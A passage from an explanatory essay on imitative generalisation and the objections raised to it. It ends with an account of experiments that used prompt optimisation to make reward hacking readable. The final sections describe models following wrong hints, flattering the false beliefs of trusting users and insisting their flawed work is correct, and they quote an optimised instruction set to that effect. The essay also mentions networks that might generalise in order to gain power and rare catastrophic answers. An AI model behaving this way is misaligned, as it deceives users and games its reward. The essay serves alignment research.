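Barnes instead suggests letting z be a network with notes explaining what its parts do. The notes might identify one neuron as a detector of dogs' ears and the output neuron as indicating a husky. People could then run the network without understanding how it detects an ear. A blind person, for example, could use detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats to classify a photograph, but would struggle with instructions for calculating those features from pixels.

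The notes can be wrong. If someone labels a snow detector as a husky detector, the network still predicts the training labels just as well. Barnes hopes that people would notice if a supposed husky detector responded to snow without any contribution from ears or fur, and would give that hypothesis a low prior. They would need to inspect the connections as well as the notes, because a label alone is not enough to judge a feature, as the mislabelled formatting feature in Sun, Yu and colleagues' reward model showed.

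### Could the search find something persuasive but false?

Asking a model to explain its predictions and penalising suspicious explanations wouldn't reliably achieve the same thing, because nothing would force the explanations to match the model's reasoning. Similarly, a penalised saliency map can look right while the classifier still uses the lake. In Christiano's method, people have to make predictions with z, so a hypothesis that sounds good but doesn't help them gets a low score.

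A false hypothesis can still help people predict the training labels, as the white-pixel rule does. Only the prior counts against such a hypothesis, and the search favours whatever people rate as plausible. If people are impressed by length or a confident tone, the search can select for those qualities instead of truth. The search also relies on models that predict people's answers, and these may be wrong about unusual texts that nobody has rated. Collecting new answers during the search, as Barnes proposes, corrects the models' errors but not people's own.

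Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Christiano's post, worried that z might contain patterns that passed information to the predicting network but meant nothing to a person. Christiano replied that the network is trained only to predict what a person would say after reading z, so hidden information wouldn't raise its score by making it right about the world where the person would be wrong. This answers the objection if the network predicts people accurately, but a search that tries many hypotheses may find those for which its predictions are inaccurate.

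Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the network in the last step could also give a catastrophic answer so rarely that training would probably never reveal it. Suppose the network learns from 1,000 human answers, then answers 10,000 more questions, and each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Hubinger agreed.

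Christiano accepted it too, and replied that random samples guarantee good behaviour only on average. Preventing rare failures would take other methods, but those methods also need some way to tell good answers from bad ones, which the proposal is meant to provide. When asked, Christiano also said that an image classifier trained in this way would still be vulnerable to small malicious changes in its input.

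Shah made a related objection in a summary of the proposal. The method gives a network an incentive to generalise as people do, but the network might do so only to gain power. Shah thought that techniques for preventing this might also solve the problem of bad priors, which might make the more complicated method unnecessary. Shah did see a benefit in a readable z, since people could use it to find out things the model had learned that would otherwise be inaccessible.

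### The closest experiment

Barnes called imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and Christiano said the original post was nowhere near a convincing argument that it would work. By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test of the full procedure, even on something as simple as the husky problem.

The closest experiment is in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026). It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. Ordinary reinforcement learning stores the strategy in the model's parameters, where people can't read it. Biddulph and Carroll instead used GEPA, a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions to increase the reward. The parameters stay the same, so whatever the model learns has to be in the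 instructions.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph, 2026) describes three tasks with flawed rewards. In one, half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. In another, the model earned more by agreeing with the false beliefs of users who had trusted AI advice in the past. In the third, the model built chains of linked words and criticised the result. Admitting a flaw could lower the score, so the model had a reason to insist that its work was correct.

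The resulting instructions were often blunt. One set told the model to check a user's history, debunk the beliefs of people who consulted professionals, and confirm those of people who followed advice without question. Instructions that led to frequent hacking described it in a large majority of cases. Models that had learned to hack at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

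Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the descriptions of hacking. This generally reduced the hacking and kept the legitimate improvements. The correction required no coefficient, and anyone who read the instructions could have made it if they recognised which ones were illegitimate.

The instructions didn't capture everything. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, which fits Barnes's concern that some knowledge is hard to put into words. Some edited instructions still caused hacking indirectly, through phrases the editing model had missed. Instructions also may not mention a fault the model already had. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the instructions didn't need to include this.

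A commenter on Biddulph's post noticed the similarity to imitative generalisation and knew of no empirical work on that idea. The experiment tests only part of it. GEPA searched for instructions that earned a high reward, regardless of whether people found them plausible, and a language model rather than a person followed them. In the husky example, nothing in the same search would have favoured the wolf-like dog over the white pixels, and whoever edited the instructions afterwards would have had to choose.
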